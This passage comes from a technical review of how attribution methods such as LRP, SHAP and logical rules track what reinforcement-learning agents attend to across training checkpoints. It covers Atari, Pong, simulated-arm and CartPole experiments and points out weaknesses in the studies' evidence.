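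The 50 states came from the play of ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents, so they cover both bad and good play. The same states were used for every checkpoint and algorithm. Collecting new states at each checkpoint of *Breakout* instead gave similar overall patterns, but changed the size of some shifts for the two value-based algorithms.

### Four algorithms on Atari games

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on *Breakout*, *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. A2C and PPO adjust a policy directly, while DQN and its variant QR-DQN learn to estimate the return of each action. Early in training on *Breakout*, agents from all four algorithms quickly shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores rose noticeably. In the other three games, early changes in attention were also broadly similar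 across algorithms.

The algorithms diverged later. To test whether the differences mattered, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in the average reward over ten episodes. These are the approximate results for *Breakout*:

| Algorithm | Attention to bricks late in training | Final score | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 60% | 200 | Almost all reward lost |
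| QR-DQN | 60% | 400 | Almost all reward lost |
| A2C and PPO | 20% | 400 | Little or none |

Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which alters a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any algorithm. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so its weakness was visible in the attention profile but not in the return.

A further experiment varied a likely cause, the size of the replay buffer, which is the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN sample repeatedly. DQN's attention to the bricks was about 25 percent with small buffers and about 60 percent with buffers of 100,000 or more steps, and the agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. Even so, a change in training that alters both the attribution and the behaviour is much better evidence than a plausible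 saliency map.

At the end of training, profiles were more alike within an algorithm than between algorithms in all four games. The p-value was 0.01 in each game, the smallest possible with 99 permutations. "Algorithm" here includes settings such as the learning rate, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule.

None of these behavioural results concerns the early shift towards the ball and paddle. Recolouring the bricks confirmed a dependence in agents that could already play, but it would be a poor test at the start of training because of the floor effect described earlier.

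### *Pong* with a second ball

Beylier and colleagues used a custom version of *Pong* to change the reward while keeping the screen similar. One variant had the usual single ball. Another added a second ball that earned no reward, and a third rewarded the agent for hitting the second ball and penalised it for missing. The training curves come from ten A2C agents per variant.

In every variant, the agents' attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the moving balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own paddle. The last shift coincided with better performance. Trained agents concentrated on the original ball if the second was worthless, and on the second if it carried rewards. Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 trained agents per variant 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly chose the ball that had received more of their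 attention, and new agents trained with the colours swapped showed the same pattern.

Attention may have moved to the opponent's paddle at one stage because the program always places that paddle at the height of the original ball. The paddle's position therefore duplicates part of the ball's position, and an agent could learn to follow the paddle instead of the ball. The profile can't show whether the agent did this, but hiding the paddle and the ball in turn at that stage would help determine it.

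Attention to the score displays is a more doubtful first stage. The displays never affect the reward, and an untrained network could easily favour them for their size or brightness. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, it received substantially more attention before any learning. The sequence may therefore begin with the balls, and the attention to the scores may only reflect how the networks were initialised.

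Changing the speed of the ball gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't change how the objects look. With a faster ball, agents eventually paid more attention to their own paddle than to the opponent's, which makes sense if they have less time to intercept the ball. This comparison used three agents per setting.

### Could the early shift happen without learning the game?

Beylier and colleagues do not report a comparison with untrained copies, although they already had most of the material for one because every run has a starting network. With ten starting networks, the lowest possible p-value in the test described earlier for untrained copies would be 1/11, or about 0.09. Comparing each agent with its own starting network is more sensitive. If the ball's share were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability of a rise in all ten runs would be 1 in 1,024.

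The similarity between algorithms is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the agents had the same layers, saw the same kinds of screen and were explained on the same states. A shared architecture can explain why their profiles started out alike but not why the profiles later changed, since a network changes only when it is trained. But architecture and screen together might determine the direction of that change. The ball and paddle move all the time, while the score display and bricks change so slowly that they are almost constant inputs. Training on nearly any signal might strengthen the network's response to the parts of the screen that vary.

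Training agents on shuffled rewards would test whether the shift in attention to the ball and paddle reflects learning the game. If the shift also appeared in those runs, it would be a general effect of training on *Breakout* screens. If it appeared only with real rewards, it would be good evidence that the agents were learning the game.

Shares can also mislead about which response changed. Suppose the attribution scores are 1 for the ball, 1 for the paddle, 6 for the bricks and 2 for the score display, so the bricks have 60 percent. If training raises the ball and the paddle to 6 each and the other scores stay the same, the bricks' share falls to 30 percent, even though the agent responds to them as strongly as before. Plotting the scores in the units of the output, next to the shares, would show this.

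### What the saliency methods measure

Sixt and colleagues found that some attribution methods, including the version of LRP used for the games, are almost independent of a network's later layers. Even in a six-layer image classifier, two random signals sent back from the last layer had a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 when they reached the first, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The Atari network is about as deep, with three convolutional layers, the hidden layer and the output layer. Tracing each hidden unit separately doesn't solve the problem because the rule is linear, so the weighted sum of the units' maps is the ordinary LRP map, apart from the 10 percent of relevance that the calculation discards.

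The profiles still depend on the weights of the early layers, so LRP can show that DQN and PPO learned to process the screen differently. LRP is much less able to show which parts of that processing affect the action.

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the blurring method, none of which has this fault. For *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, they plotted training curves using five agents per algorithm. The curves had broadly the same shape across methods, although the shares differed. DQN and QR-DQN favoured the bricks under every method. For PPO and A2C, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did, possibly because noise spread from neighbouring objects. For the custom *Pong* game, they compared the methods only on trained agents. The preferred ball was the same under each method, but LRP separated the two balls more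 clearly.

However, Beylier and colleagues applied these other methods to the activity of the last hidden layer, not to the action. They measured how much a pixel changes the hidden units' activity, which leaves out the output layer. So neither LRP nor the replications provide much evidence about whether the output layer uses what the hidden units detect.

This matters most early in training. Hidden units might respond to the ball well before the output layer turns that response into useful movements. Attention would then rise before the score, as it did in *Breakout*. This would show the order in which the parts of the network learn, but not yet that the agent relies on the ball. An analyst could check whether it does by erasing the ball from the 50 states at each checkpoint and measuring the change in the action probabilities.

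The claim that attention moved first also depends on how sensitive the two measures are. When the score is near zero, it can't reflect small improvements in play, but the share of attention on the ball can change from the first update. A stricter comparison would record when each measure reached half of its total rise in each run, then count the runs in which attention got there first.

### A simulated arm that learns in stages

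Some tasks have stages that a final success rate doesn't measure. Beylier and colleagues studied a simulated human arm that uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. At first, most of the reward came from moving the hand towards the joystick, and the agent's attention to proprioception, the sense of joint positions and forces, increased. Once the reward depended on parking, its attention moved to vision. An agent in the reaching stage has little success at parking, but its attributions fit the skill it is learning. This is probably the best example of an early attribution that a strict performance threshold would wrongly discard.

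Another task with the same arm shows the danger of ignoring performance. The arm has to press the button that a display indicates. Agents depended more on proprioception than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved. When Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random, attention to the buttons was significantly higher (p = 0.009). They suggest that the original agents had overfitted to a redundant cue.

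But the agents with moving buttons had an average score of −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the original agents. The experiment compared competent agents with agents that mostly hadn't learned the task, so the extra attention could come from the moving buttons or from incomplete training. Comparing the agents with moving buttons to early checkpoints of the original agents with similar scores would help separate the two explanations. With plain gradients, the difference was in the same direction but inconclusive.

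### Rules and internal features that change during training

Logical rules, like saliency maps, can explain an agent's behavior. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' actions at successive checkpoints and used a program to find short rules that fit them. For example, one rule for a warehouse robot is to move forward if it carries nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. The paper's activation rate measures how often the rules imply the action the agent took.

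For two robots that learned to deliver shelves together, this rate rose from about 8 percent at the start to almost 30 percent, averaged over ten seeds, and levelled off before the return did. Most of the change came from loading shelves, while the rates for movements stayed nearly constant, so the rates showed which skill was forming, which the return curve alone would not have shown.

The share of an agent's actions that the rules match can also show when an early explanation is unreliable. Veronese and colleagues measure a feature's importance by counting how often it appears in the rules. If the rules match only 8 percent of the agent's actions, they can't support a claim about which features the agent uses, however sensible they look, and even 30 percent is low. A SHAP chart doesn't include a comparable number, though an analyst could add one by testing whether changing the top inputs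 changes the action.

These rules come from states that the agents themselves visited, so a change in the rules can come from the policy or from the states. In another task, an agent tries to reach a target that two others defend. The activation rate for its vertical moves fell to zero. Veronese and colleagues trace this to the situations the agent met, in which the landmarks were often side by side and it rarely moved vertically any more. The same rules might have looked much more stable if tested on a fixed set of states.

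Work on language models raises a related problem with rankings. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same base models on 47,000 mathematics problems. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and others by supervised tuning, imitating worked solutions from a stronger model. At five checkpoints, the researchers used a sparse crosscoder, which describes the activity of two models with one set of features, to identify the 50 features most specific to the tuned model.

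Many of the same features stayed in the top 50 throughout supervised tuning, but during reinforcement learning the top 50 shared almost no features from one checkpoint to the next until the end of training. Shi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reordering the features that matter. If the same were true of inputs to a small controller, an early ranking would be of very little use for predicting the next one.

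The reordering may also come from small errors in nearly tied scores, as with the tiny SHAP values of a barely trained policy. Shi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced few features that were strongly specific to the tuned model. The learning rate was 50 times lower for reinforcement learning, which could itself have kept the differences small. Each checkpoint also had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues do not explain how they matched features between checkpoints, although they warn elsewhere that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable. Their features are internal patterns of activity, not inputs, so the result is at most an analogy for sensor rankings.

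### A weak example from CartPole

Mishra, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRL-Lite*, plotted SHAP values during training for CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. They write that importances fluctuated early on and that the pole's angle then became dominant, which they treat as a sign that interpretable behaviour had emerged. This pattern would support the use of early attributions, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper doesn't report the number of seeds or the returns, and it doesn't include a comparison with an untrained network. The text also describes a change over time, while the heat map's caption calls the angle consistently dominant.

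The labels may also be wrong. Mishra and colleagues identify the first input as the pole's angle, but in standard CartPole the first input is the cart's position and the third is the angle. Unless their software reorders the inputs, the growing line belongs to cart position, which comes last of the four in their own table of importances. The match with physics doesn't confirm their labels, because they may have read the plot with the expected answer in mind.

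### Explainers that lag behind the agent

Recomputing Shapley values for every checkpoint can take a lot of computation. Beechey and Şimşek's alternative is to train an explainer network alongside the agent. The explainer corrects only part of its error with each update, while the agent keeps changing.

A simple model shows how far behind it can fall. Suppose each policy update moves the correct attribution by δ, and each explainer update removes a tenth of the remaining error. With m explainer updates per policy update, the error settles at

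$$g = \delta\,\frac{0.9^m}{1-0.9^m}.$$

| Explainer updates per policy update | Error, in multiples of δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.005 |

With one update each, the explainer describes the policy as it was nine updates ago. The gap is proportional to δ, so it is largest when the policy is changing fastest. That fits the error spikes in the Mastermind experiment, which came in the period when accuracy matters most for studying learning.

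The real system has further sources of delay. The explainer learns from a second network, which estimates the agent's output when some inputs are hidden and must also adjust as the agent changes. Both networks learn from stored experience, much of it produced by older versions of the policy. Beechey and Şimşek correct for this by weighting each stored action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. In a separate test on a finished agent, this weighting reduced the second network's error, but not to the level achieved with new data.

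A lag would also distort conclusions about timing. If an agent began to use pressure just before its return rose, a slow explainer might show the change only after the rise, and the analyst would get the order wrong. Beylier and colleagues avoided this problem by computing each profile directly from the network at that checkpoint. That is the better choice for a controller with seven inputs, because exact values for 120 states, with 128 coalitions and 1,024 background states, take only about 16 million runs of a small network per checkpoint.

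### Conditions for reading a trajectory

A series of attributions across training checkpoints is more trustworthy than a single early snapshot if the experiment's design rules out explanations for the changes that are unrelated to learning the task. The Atari experiments rule out some of these explanations fully and others only partly.

| Condition | Error it guards against | Atari experiments |
|---|---|---|
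| Fixed states | A change in the states looks like a change in the policy | Met, with 50 states |
| Many seeds | One run's accidents look like a general pattern | Ten agents per algorithm |
| Step-zero baseline | The bias of untrained networks looks like early learning | No formal comparison |
| Several methods | A quirk of one formula looks like a property of the agent | Four methods, none a good test of the output layer |
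| Behavioural test | A response inside the network looks like reliance | Bricks only, mainly late in training |

With little extra work, Bezold and colleagues could have tracked how the attributions in their early compressor chart changed during training. They could have saved the network at iterations 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 and at the end of training for each of ten seeds, then computed attributions for all 70 networks on the states they already had. This would have combined the iteration-zero and repeated-seed checks suggested earlier.

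For the behavioural test, they would blind the agent to each input at every checkpoint and record how the setpoints change. Suppose pressure's effect on the setpoints grew in all ten runs while the return was still flat. That would be good evidence that training was building a dependence on pressure before it improved control, particularly if agents trained on shuffled rewards showed no such growth. They would still need to check the sign of the response.
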